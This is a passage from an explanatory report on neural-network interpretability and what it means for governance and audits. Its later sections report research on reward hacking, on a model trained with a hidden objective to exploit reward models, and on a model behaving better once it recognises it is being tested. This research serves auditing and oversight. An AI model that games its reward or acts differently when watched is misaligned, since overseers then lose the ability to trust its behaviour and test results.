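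- It counts the bits of surprise left in the explanation. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss, and checking whether a parameter is positive costs about one bit. Training also selects one set of parameters from a vast number, and that selection can be measured in bits too. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the explanation has no more bits of surprise than the selection, so that no part of the network's success still looks like a coincidence.

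The ten-parameter network passes this test. ARC used 14 bits to check the signs and sizes of parameters, 4 bits to compare pairs of numbers, and about 22 bits to establish that two other pairs were almost equal. It considers the total of about 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of selection done by training.

The largest of its networks that ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters. It finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC is less sure that its explanation of this network is complete. A case-by-case account would have been too long to count as an explanation, so ARC relied on approximate symmetries in the parameters.

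The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what several of its 16 neurons do. One roughly tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another tracks how much the latest number raises that maximum. But most of the other neurons have many strong connections, and the small errors in these descriptions add up. ARC couldn't turn what it had learned into a good estimate of the network's accuracy, and says that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

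Readers who attempted the challenge found more of the structure. One closely matched the activity of four neurons using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the network became 100% accurate when every number except the two largest was set to zero. Neither supplied the accuracy estimate that ARC had asked for.

A person doing one operation a second could run this network on ten numbers in less than two hours. It therefore arguably meets Lipton's test of simulatability. Yet the people who have studied it most can't fully explain why it works, so following every operation isn't enough to understand it.

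ARC's standard is stricter than most governance purposes require. An auditor could discover that a network uses an applicant's postcode without being able to deduce how often its decisions are right. ARC says that "interpretability" may not be the best word for its approach. The strict standard is still useful for testing claims of complete understanding, because a plausible story about a few neurons wouldn't meet it.

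### Testing a circuit by removing everything else

For language models, researchers usually look only for the circuit behind one behaviour. They then remove the rest of the network to test whether the circuit alone can produce that behaviour.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary". In more than 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other one 99.3% of the time. The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to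 the output.

Removing a component is harder than it sounds. Setting its output to zero can disrupt later components that depend on its usual level. Wang and colleagues instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a name is present but not which name it is. They then judged the circuit by three criteria:

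- Faithfulness means that the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model.
- Completeness means that it contains every component the model uses for the task.
- Minimality means that it contains no irrelevant components.

A circuit can be faithful without being complete. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that normally don't copy the name but start to do so when the usual heads are removed. An auditor who switched off one component and saw no change in the output could wrongly conclude that it played no part. The researchers' circuit for choosing one word did much better on tests of completeness than a simpler faithful one, but failed the hardest of them. It also leaves out the model's layers of neurons, although the model can't do the task if all of those after the first are removed.

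### Training networks to have fewer connections

OpenAI researchers have since tried to make circuits simpler by changing how the network is trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while repeatedly setting all but the largest weights to zero. (Weights are the parameters that connect one part of a network to another.) In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks and had a program search for the smallest circuit that could do each one.

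One task is to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of mark, and another's output is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The whole circuit has 12 small parts and nine connections.

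*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by a researcher who worked on these models, compares such circuits with the one that identifies indirect objects.

| | Indirect-object circuit (2022) | Quotation-mark circuit (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Existing model of English | New sparse model of Python code |
| Main components | 26 attention heads with 64 channels each | Two neurons and two channels of one attention head |
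| Layers of neurons | Not explained | Included |
| What replaces the removed parts | Averages over similar sentences | Averages over the whole range of training text |

The essay says that circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons can now explain behaviours "of roughly similar complexity". Whether the behaviours are similarly complex is a matter of judgment, since choosing a quotation mark is arguably easier than choosing a name. Gao and colleagues also picked the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple. Their comparison of sparse and ordinary models on the same tasks is better evidence. When the two kinds of model were equally good at predicting code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

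In tests, the models could still do the tasks when everything outside the relevant circuit was frozen at its average value, but they did much worse when only the circuit was removed.

Gao and colleagues also used one circuit to predict a failure. To decide whether to close a single list or a nested one, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the average with a cut-off. To use invented numbers, suppose the cut-off is 0.075, and in 20 tokens of text two brackets give an average of 0.10 and one bracket gives 0.05. If the text grows to 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, and the model should mistake the nested list for a single one. The researchers found that long lists did cause this mistake. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that studying a sparse model can reveal something about models that were not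 trained to be readable.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, partly because current chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers. At that rate, a model that would normally cost \$1 million to train would cost \$100 million to \$1 billion. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also found it difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters.

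These models also do not explain existing ones. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A test on a second task had a weaker effect. The results are encouraging, but they cover only two simple behaviours of a four-layer model.

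### How many weights have a meaning

A readable circuit for one task doesn't mean that the rest of the model is readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights across the whole range of text a model handles. They removed a weight, found where in the text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For example, one weight mattered near verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted".

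They then tested the rule on new text. Suppose removing a weight raises the model's error from 2.000 to 2.010 (these numbers are also invented). Restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.002, which recovers 80% of the loss. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply lowers the error to 2.009, which recovers 10%. The rule's score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so it is 80%, above the pass mark of 75%. They disqualified any rule that applied to more than half of the text, because otherwise a rule that always applies would pass.

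In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, about 15% of the non-zero weights passed reliably. In another, 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model of the same design and 0.4% in a small general-purpose language model. Sparse training helps a great deal, but most of the non-zero weights still have no short description that passes. These rules also describe when a weight matters, but not what it contributes. Even the sparse models fall far short of the second reading of "every step", in which each intermediate quantity has a meaning.

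One stricter test of a circuit is to swap two internal values that supposedly mean the same thing, which shouldn't change the model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet this standard. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures researchers have devised.

### Starting from a known algorithm

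Another approach is to begin with a readable method and limit how far training can change it. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, tried this for recognising textures in images. They set a network's parameters so that it exactly carried out the scattering transform, a known procedure that measures how much of an image consists of patterns of a given scale and direction. They then trained the network on real images with a penalty of

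$$\lambda \lVert \Theta - \Theta_0 \rVert^2$$

where $\Theta_0$ is the original set of parameters, $\Theta$ is the current set, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the two closer together.

The limit can also improve accuracy. With very few training images, the network did better than the unchanged procedure, a version of itself that started from random parameters, and a competing design. With more images, the competing design overtook it on the data set that least resembled textures. After training, the network's filters still looked like those of the original procedure.

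Zhang and colleagues claim only that the trained network "roughly" keeps its original interpretation. The penalty limits the overall change in the parameters, but many small changes could still combine to alter a decision. The method also requires someone to know a suitable algorithm in advance. That may be realistic for textures or some medical signals, but nobody has such an algorithm for answering open-ended questions.

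### What follows for large models

These studies suggest that size alone doesn't explain why neural networks are opaque. If specialists can't fully explain a network with 432 parameters, faster computers and more patience won't be enough to explain one with a billion. ARC argues that researchers probably won't fully understand large models until they can easily explain networks with a few hundred parameters. Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

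Full understanding may still be possible despite these failures, and partial understanding can be useful. For example, Gao and colleagues predicted the failure on long lists without knowing what most of the model did. A regulator who asks for a developer's circuit analysis could also ask how the model behaved when the developer removed the circuit and, separately, everything outside it. But a law that required a complete explanation of every neural network would today exclude almost all of them, including some small enough to print on a single page.

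## What has been read inside large language models

Researchers can explain parts of a large language model's computation, but nobody can yet explain all of it. In some cases, researchers have found an intermediate step that never appears in the model's text, changed it, and got the answer they predicted. But their methods miss much of the computation and mostly explain one token at a time, so they are much better at finding a problem than at showing that a model doesn't have one.

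### More concepts than neurons

Trying to read a language model by labeling its neurons one by one mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which researchers call superposition. The model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

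Two neurons can store three concepts in this way. In an invented example, "tax" sets the neurons to 1 and 0, "Texas" to −0.5 and 0.87, and "tennis" to −0.5 and −0.87. If several concepts are present, their values add up. To measure one concept, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's value by the value that concept sets for it, adds the products and treats a negative total as zero.

| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for tax | Reading for Texas | Reading for tennis |
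|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tax | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax and Texas | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works well when one concept is present, less well when two are, and not at all when all three are. A network can use it because most concepts are absent from most text. But neither neuron represents a single concept, so if the first is at −0.5, the topic could be Texas or tennis.

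### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes the list of activity values $x$ from one layer of the language model, turns it into a much longer list $f$ of feature strengths, and then tries to rebuild the original list from those features:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The tables $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the lists $b_e$ and $b_d$ are the autoencoder's own parameters, and ReLU again replaces negative values with zero. Training looks for the parameters that minimise

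$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second is a penalty on active features, which pushes most of them to zero. (The program also has to limit the size of the numbers in $W_d$, or it could avoid the penalty by making every feature weak and every connection strong.)

Whoever sets $\lambda$ decides how much error to accept for a shorter description, much like whoever sets the penalty on rules in a rule list. Suppose one feature reconstructs a layer's activity with an error of 0.30, and adding a second feature with a strength of 0.5 would reduce the error to 0.22. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the second feature adds a penalty of 0.05 but reduces the error by 0.08, so training keeps it. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.10, which is more than the reduction in error, so training drops the feature even if the language model uses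 what it represents.

Researchers then look at the passages of text where a feature is most active and label it, for example, "Texas" or "legal language". By mid-2024 they had done this for models with billions of parameters, according to Barez and colleagues. Their survey also lists the method's known faults. Some features never become active, some duplicate others, and some change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. The last fault is a reason to doubt that the features are the model's real parts.

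Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could test every possible sum of two-digit numbers. Nobody can test every possible input for a feature labelled "harmful request". They also collected twelve prompts that a model completed with the word "during", but found no feature that was active in all of them. The model had a family of narrower features instead of a single "say 'during'" feature.

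### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. To trace those links, Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activity, whereas a transcoder reproduces what the model's neurons do to it, again with few active features at a time. The researchers replaced all the layers of neurons with the transcoder and called the result a replacement model.

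They then drew an attribution graph for one prompt, working back from the output token to the features that contributed to it, and from those to the features behind them. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to "say Austin" has a strength of 0.6, it contributes 1.2. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, so the graph works a little like a points sheet for each feature.

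Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might instead have memorised a similar sentence. The graph had these main paths:

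1. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital.
3. Both groups activated features that promote the word "Austin", which raised its score in the output.
4. A more direct connection also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through Texas.

So the replacement model used both the two-step method and a shortcut. To find out whether the original model did too, Lindsey and colleagues changed the activity of each group of features in the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the Texas features weakened, the "name a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the "name a capital" group, the model produced words that weren't capitals.

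In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the same sentence and noted which features stood for California. Then they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain unless the original model used something like a "which state" step. That step fits the second reading of "every step", because it is an intermediate quantity with a meaning.

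Other cases were less predictable. When the model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made it write a different line ending in "habit". When the model added numbers, one path worked out the last digit while another estimated the size of the sum. This had little to do with the method the model described when asked, which is further evidence that its written account of its reasoning needs checking. Researchers at five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since worked on replicating and extending the graphs, according to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools.

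### How much the graphs leave out

The Dallas analysis succeeded, but Lindsey and colleagues say that such successes are the minority and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The two Anthropic papers give several measures of what is missing.

| Measure | Result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model's top next token matches the original's | 50% | Small 18-layer research model |
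| Error in imitating the layers of neurons | 11.5% | Small 18-layer research model |
| Error in imitating the layers of neurons | 21.7% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Prompts on which the graph gave "satisfying insight" | About a quarter | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Output that one graph explains | One token | Both |

The 50% figure comes from a test that used only tokens the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text, which is full of easy tokens, would probably be higher. However, the figure is for the small model, and the transcoder for Haiku had almost twice the error.

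For a particular prompt, the researchers add whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original only because of these nodes. In one test, a user asked in scrambled spelling for malware to search for passwords, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

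The graphs also take attention as given, recording what information the attention heads moved between words but not why. Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and correctly chose B. The graph traced the answer to features that were active on option B, but it didn't show how the model had picked out 1945, which was the main step that needed explaining. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

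A third gap is that the graph shows only active features. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. If the model invents an answer, something may have wrongly suppressed these features. They would then be missing from the graph, and an investigator would have to already suspect the suppression and add them by hand.

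Making a graph small enough to read removes still more. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 out of 1 for completeness. Cutting it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. A person could probably take in the 27-node graph, and a judge might prefer it, but it is the least complete of the three.

The number of steps depends partly on the tool. Paths from prompt to answer averaged 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with transcoders that each imitate a single layer. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not match the original model's computation. In an example about Copenhagen, the single-layer version showed features for the city and for Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version merged this into one early step. Training penalizes active features, which may encourage this merging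 because a shorter chain needs fewer of them. A step count given to a court as expert evidence might therefore describe the transcoder rather than the model.

Interventions can catch some of these errors. One layer later, changes to the replacement model had much the same effect as changes to the original model, but the effects diverged over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for effects between nearby layers than for long chains of effects.

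If an account of a decision has 20 steps and a researcher reads each one correctly with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, she will get the whole chain right only about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$). At 0.99 per step, she will get it right about 82% of the time, and reaching 95% would require about 99.7% per step. Real errors aren't independent, because one wrong assumption can make several readings wrong, while a successful swap like the one with California supports several at once. Some purposes also don't require the whole chain. For example, a claimant who wants to show that a model used her nationality needs only the reading of that step to be right.

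Length is also a practical obstacle. Lindsey and colleagues say that, when the method works, a trained person usually gets the overall picture of a graph within one or two hours. With one graph per token, a 200-token answer would take 200 to 400 hours, and at their success rate about 150 of the 200 graphs wouldn't give a satisfying account.

### Reading words the model hasn't written

A newer method gives up on tracing connections and only looks for intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. They measure how a tiny change in activity at one point in the text would change the model's final layer at that point and later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

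$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity in layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying any activity by $J_\ell$ and passing the result through the model's output stage gives a ranked list of the words that this kind of activity tends to make the model produce, immediately or later. Averaging separates a general tendency to say "Texas" from effects specific to one sentence.

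The lists often contain words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five, but the lens picked up "halfway" and "done" along the way. Gurnee and colleagues call the whole set of such representations the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at complex reasoning.

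*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the J-space to the "global workspace", a theory of which information in the brain is available for speech and reasoning. The evidence that much of the computation happens outside the J-space matters more here than the comparison. In an external commentary on the paper, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) put the J-space at less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activity. They also describe an experiment in which the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, but it continued the passage in Spanish.

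The model must therefore have had another source of information about the language, which the swap didn't change. A lender's model could likewise hold an applicant's nationality in two places. An auditor might remove "foreign" from the J-space and see the model's stated reasons change, while nationality still lowered the applicant's score through another path.

The commentary includes a separate assessment by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His group reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of Claude. He also reports that ten short prompts are enough to build a usable lens. But the lens finds only the values a model holds, not how the model calculates them. For the lender's score, it might find "15 points" without finding the rule that awards them.

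The lens also finds only concepts that match a single token. Many models split numbers into digits, so an intermediate result of 22 may have no token of its own. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases, but Nanda still expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there.

### Whether to aim for complete understanding

These partial successes have divided the field. In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety and judge each method by whether it helps with a concrete test task.

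The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. It had spent much of 2024 improving measures such as reconstruction error without finding out what better scores were useful for. When it tested the features on a task, it expected classifiers built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. The team concluded that autoencoders are good at finding things nobody was looking for, but that simpler methods usually work better once researchers know what they want to find.

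Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer, whereas a proper debugger may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works now.

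Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests, but Gao thinks researchers can still measure progress on weaker tests and gradually make them stricter. He worries more about incentives, because a result that passes a stricter test often looks no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test.

A reader of the essay raised a more basic objection. No one can hold every detail of a large model in mind, so "full understanding" might have to mean being able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But a perfect answer to even one question requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires knowing the whole model. A good answer may be achievable, but the reader wondered why anyone would then call the project ambitious rather than pragmatic. Another reader replied that partial methods are also limited,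 because training a model to look good on them rewards hiding what they detect.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that years of work had produced little of practical use, and that large models may be too complex to reduce to mechanisms people can grasp. Hendrycks would rather study broad patterns of activity across a network. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, has answered sceptics of interpretability by arguing that no amount of behavioural testing can guarantee what a model will do with inputs nobody has tried, so anyone who wants guarantees has to look inside. Potts is right about the limits of testing, but his argument doesn't show that anyone can understand a model's internals well enough to provide those guarantees.

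Barez and colleagues take a position between these views. They think behavioural tests can miss serious problems, such as a model that behaves well only during testing, but say it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods can catch what those tests miss. They also warn that a partial or mistaken account can give people false confidence.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, a target that falls short of complete understanding. The deadline is close, and the published evidence doesn't suggest that Anthropic is near the target. Nanda wrote in 2026 that he didn't expect the Jacobian lens to reliably flag everything important, or even to help in every investigation, and that basically no existing technique would meet that standard. Anthropic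 may have better unpublished tools, but outsiders can't count those as evidence.

Gao hopes for complete accounts of models one day, while Nanda's team thinks the effort is better spent elsewhere. For governance, their positions differ less than they seem to, because neither claims that anyone has such an account of a large model now.

### What partial reading has found in audits

The best argument for partial reading is that it has found things in tests where the right answer was known. For one test, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup.

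Lindsey and colleagues found that features for these flaws were active in every conversation in which the model played the assistant, even on unrelated topics. Suppressing the features changed the soup ingredient from chocolate to "vegetables", so the hidden goal was a real cause of the answer. But the graph also showed that most of the influence towards chocolate came from other paths, which led directly from cooking to chocolate. An auditor who reported only the hidden goal would have missed this larger cause.

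In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model of this kind to four teams who didn't know what its goal was. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, didn't. This is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but weaker evidence for reading the model's internals in particular, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

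The Jacobian lens produced similar findings. It found "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. When researchers gave a model fabricated search results, the lens detected "fake" and "injection", although the model's answer didn't necessarily mention suspicion. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of this explanation on a first reading. He considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them. He also notes that training a model towards one narrow goal tends to fill its internals with that goal, which may make planted problems easier to find than natural ones.

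Before Anthropic released its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing tests fell to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a circuit or a complete account of the model to do this, and sparse autoencoders did no better than a simpler way of finding the pattern. The result showed that the 0% was wrong, but the 8% isn't a precise estimate of how the model would behave in the world, because the subtraction only partly removed the recognition and may have had other effects.

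### Whether an outsider could verify that a mechanism is absent

In each of these findings, researchers claimed that a mechanism was present and supported the claim with an intervention. An outsider with access to the model's parameters can repeat that kind of test. If a developer says that its model works out the state before the capital, a regulator's expert can choose a new pair of cities, predict the answer and do the swap herself. She can then check whether the output changes as predicted, without having to trust the developer's labels.

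A claim that a mechanism is absent is much harder to check. Suppose a lender says that nothing in its model uses nationality. The expert finds no feature labelled "nationality", but the autoencoder may have missed it, split it into many narrower features or left it in the reconstruction error. The model may also use nationality through attention, or only for certain applicants. If she switches off a suspicious part, a backup may take over and leave the output unchanged, as in the circuit for completing sentences with names. These gaps do little harm when she is trying to prove that a mechanism exists, but any of them could hide one that the lender says is absent.

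Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that if their own method found no problem in a model, that would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking the model safe. The size of the update depends on how often the method finds problems that exist. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous mechanism, and the search never raises a false alarm.

| Share of real problems the search finds | Chance of a problem after a clean search |
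|---:|---:|
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A clean result would be very reassuring with a 99% detection rate, but it hardly matters with a 30% rate. Nobody can tell which row applies without measuring the detection rate, so a developer that reports a clean search without one has told the regulator very little.

An outsider could roughly measure how reliably the developer's team detects such mechanisms. She could plant mechanisms in copies of the model, some using nationality and some not, and ask the team to identify which ones use it. If the team got 18 of 20 right, its clean report on the real model would deserve some weight. Given Nanda's warning about planted problems, the test would probably overstate the method's reliability, and she would have to repeat it after any substantial retraining. The developer would also have to hand over the parameters or let her work on its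 premises, though with an open-weight model she could do much of the test alone.

The lender could make a narrower, more easily checked claim about the effect of nationality rather than the mechanism. An auditor can check it by changing the nationality in files, as in the discrimination test described earlier. If no decision changes in 10,000 randomly chosen files, she can be 95% confident that a change of nationality would alter fewer than 0.03% of decisions on files of that kind. She doesn't need features or graphs for this. The test wouldn't catch a mechanism that responds only to some rare combination of details, but the internal methods could help by suggesting which unusual files to try.

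## Experiments on what people do with a readable model

The glass-box ideal assumes that people who can see a model's steps will understand them and notice errors in them. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same advice with and without the workings behind it. Short, readable models make it easier for people to predict the model's output. But they don't reliably help people catch its mistakes, and in some experiments they made that harder. On average, explanations of complex models have done little to improve people's decisions.

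Discussions of interpretability often run together four outcomes, which a loan officer using the lender's points score can illustrate:

- Felt understanding: she says that she understands the score.
- Prediction of the model: she can work out from an applicant's file that the score will be 35.
- Error detection: she notices that the score is misleading for this applicant.
- Better final decisions: she refuses fewer people who would have repaid, and lends to fewer who don't.

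### Pricing flats in New York

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured most of these outcomes separately, in four experiments with about 3,800 people recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Four groups had help from a linear model that used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. A fifth group had no model. The four groups saw the same predicted price for almost every flat, so any difference between them had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

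After practising on ten flats, participants priced twelve more. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then gave their own estimate.

People who could see the weights of the two-input model were much better at guessing its answers. They only had to do a short sum, with \$350,000 for each bathroom and \$1,000 for each square foot. The test statistics imply a gap of roughly 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how widely participants' results spread around the average). But these people followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-input model as a black box. On ordinary flats, participants would have done better on average by copying the model's price. Having a model made people more accurate, but being able to read it made no meaningful difference to their accuracy.

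The last two flats were chosen because the model would misprice them. It ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it prices a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms \$700,000 above a flat of the same size with one bathroom. Participants who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than participants who saw a black box. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations. It was about 0.3 in a second experiment, in which 750 new participants did the same task with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels. For a less unusual flat, with two bathrooms, neither experiment found a significant difference in how closely people followed the model.

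Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the flat. People who had just guessed the model's inflated price correctly might also have anchored on it. In the third experiment, participants priced every flat before they saw the model, and the readable model's disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's price, but the disadvantage returned, at about 0.35 standard deviations, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain it. The disadvantage largely disappeared when a red message warned participants about the flat's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

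A lender would find it harder to give such a warning. The researchers knew which flats were odd and described the problem in their message, whereas a lender would need a second program to recognise unusual applicants, and that program would miss some. It would be cheaper to ask loan officers to write down their own view before they see the score. But the evidence for this approach is weaker, because it comes from comparing separate experiments that also differed in other ways.

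In an unplanned analysis of the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output, following it and pricing ordinary flats. The weight for the total number of rooms was negative because the model had already counted bedrooms. Like the vaccination weight in Lipton's flu example, it was correct but may have looked like an error.

### Simple models that people misread

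In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested people closer to the real users of public-sector models. They recruited 168 Americans who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. The school workers saw models that predict which students will fail, so that schools can offer them tutoring. The property workers saw models that pick out expensive houses for tax inspectors to visit. Each person worked with one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear model, and one random forest, with or without a SHAP explanation. They predicted the model's output for one case and named the input that they thought mattered most to the model overall.

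The readable models had no significant advantage in either task. Decision trees did worst in the second. Many people chose the input at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch, although the researchers had told them how much each input mattered.

This is weaker evidence against readable models than it sounds. Users of the random forest also learned the overall importance of each input, which is nearly the answer to the second task, so the model wasn't a complete black box. Some participants misread that task as a question about the individual student or house. Each comparison used about 160 answers per kind of model in each field, so it could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. Bell and colleagues are also inconsistent about how well people felt they understood the models. They first report that people found the readable models significantly more confusing,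 then say that none of their four measures differed.

A model's layout also affects how well people read it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* compared several layouts by accuracy, speed and confidence. Its inexperienced users did best on all three with tables, and did worse as the models grew. But no layout is best in every experiment. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes one experiment in which trees beat tables for following investment strategies, and another in which structured text beat both for finding the conditions that applied to a case. It also reports that people read separate if-then rules more quickly and accurately than a rule list, where the order matters. A law that accepted any decision tree or rule list as "interpretable" would not account for these differences.

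People can also read an explanation correctly and then conclude too much from it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues gave 200 people explanations of a decision tree or a logistic regression. They tested each person on one statement that the explanation supported and one that it left open. For example, an explanation might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with a smaller debt, but this doesn't show that debt was the model's most important input. The explanations people understood best, such as charts of each input's importance, were also the ones they most often over-interpreted. People who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. If an agency asks claimants only whether an explanation was clear, the most misleading explanation could therefore get the best ratings.

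### Whether explanations improve decisions

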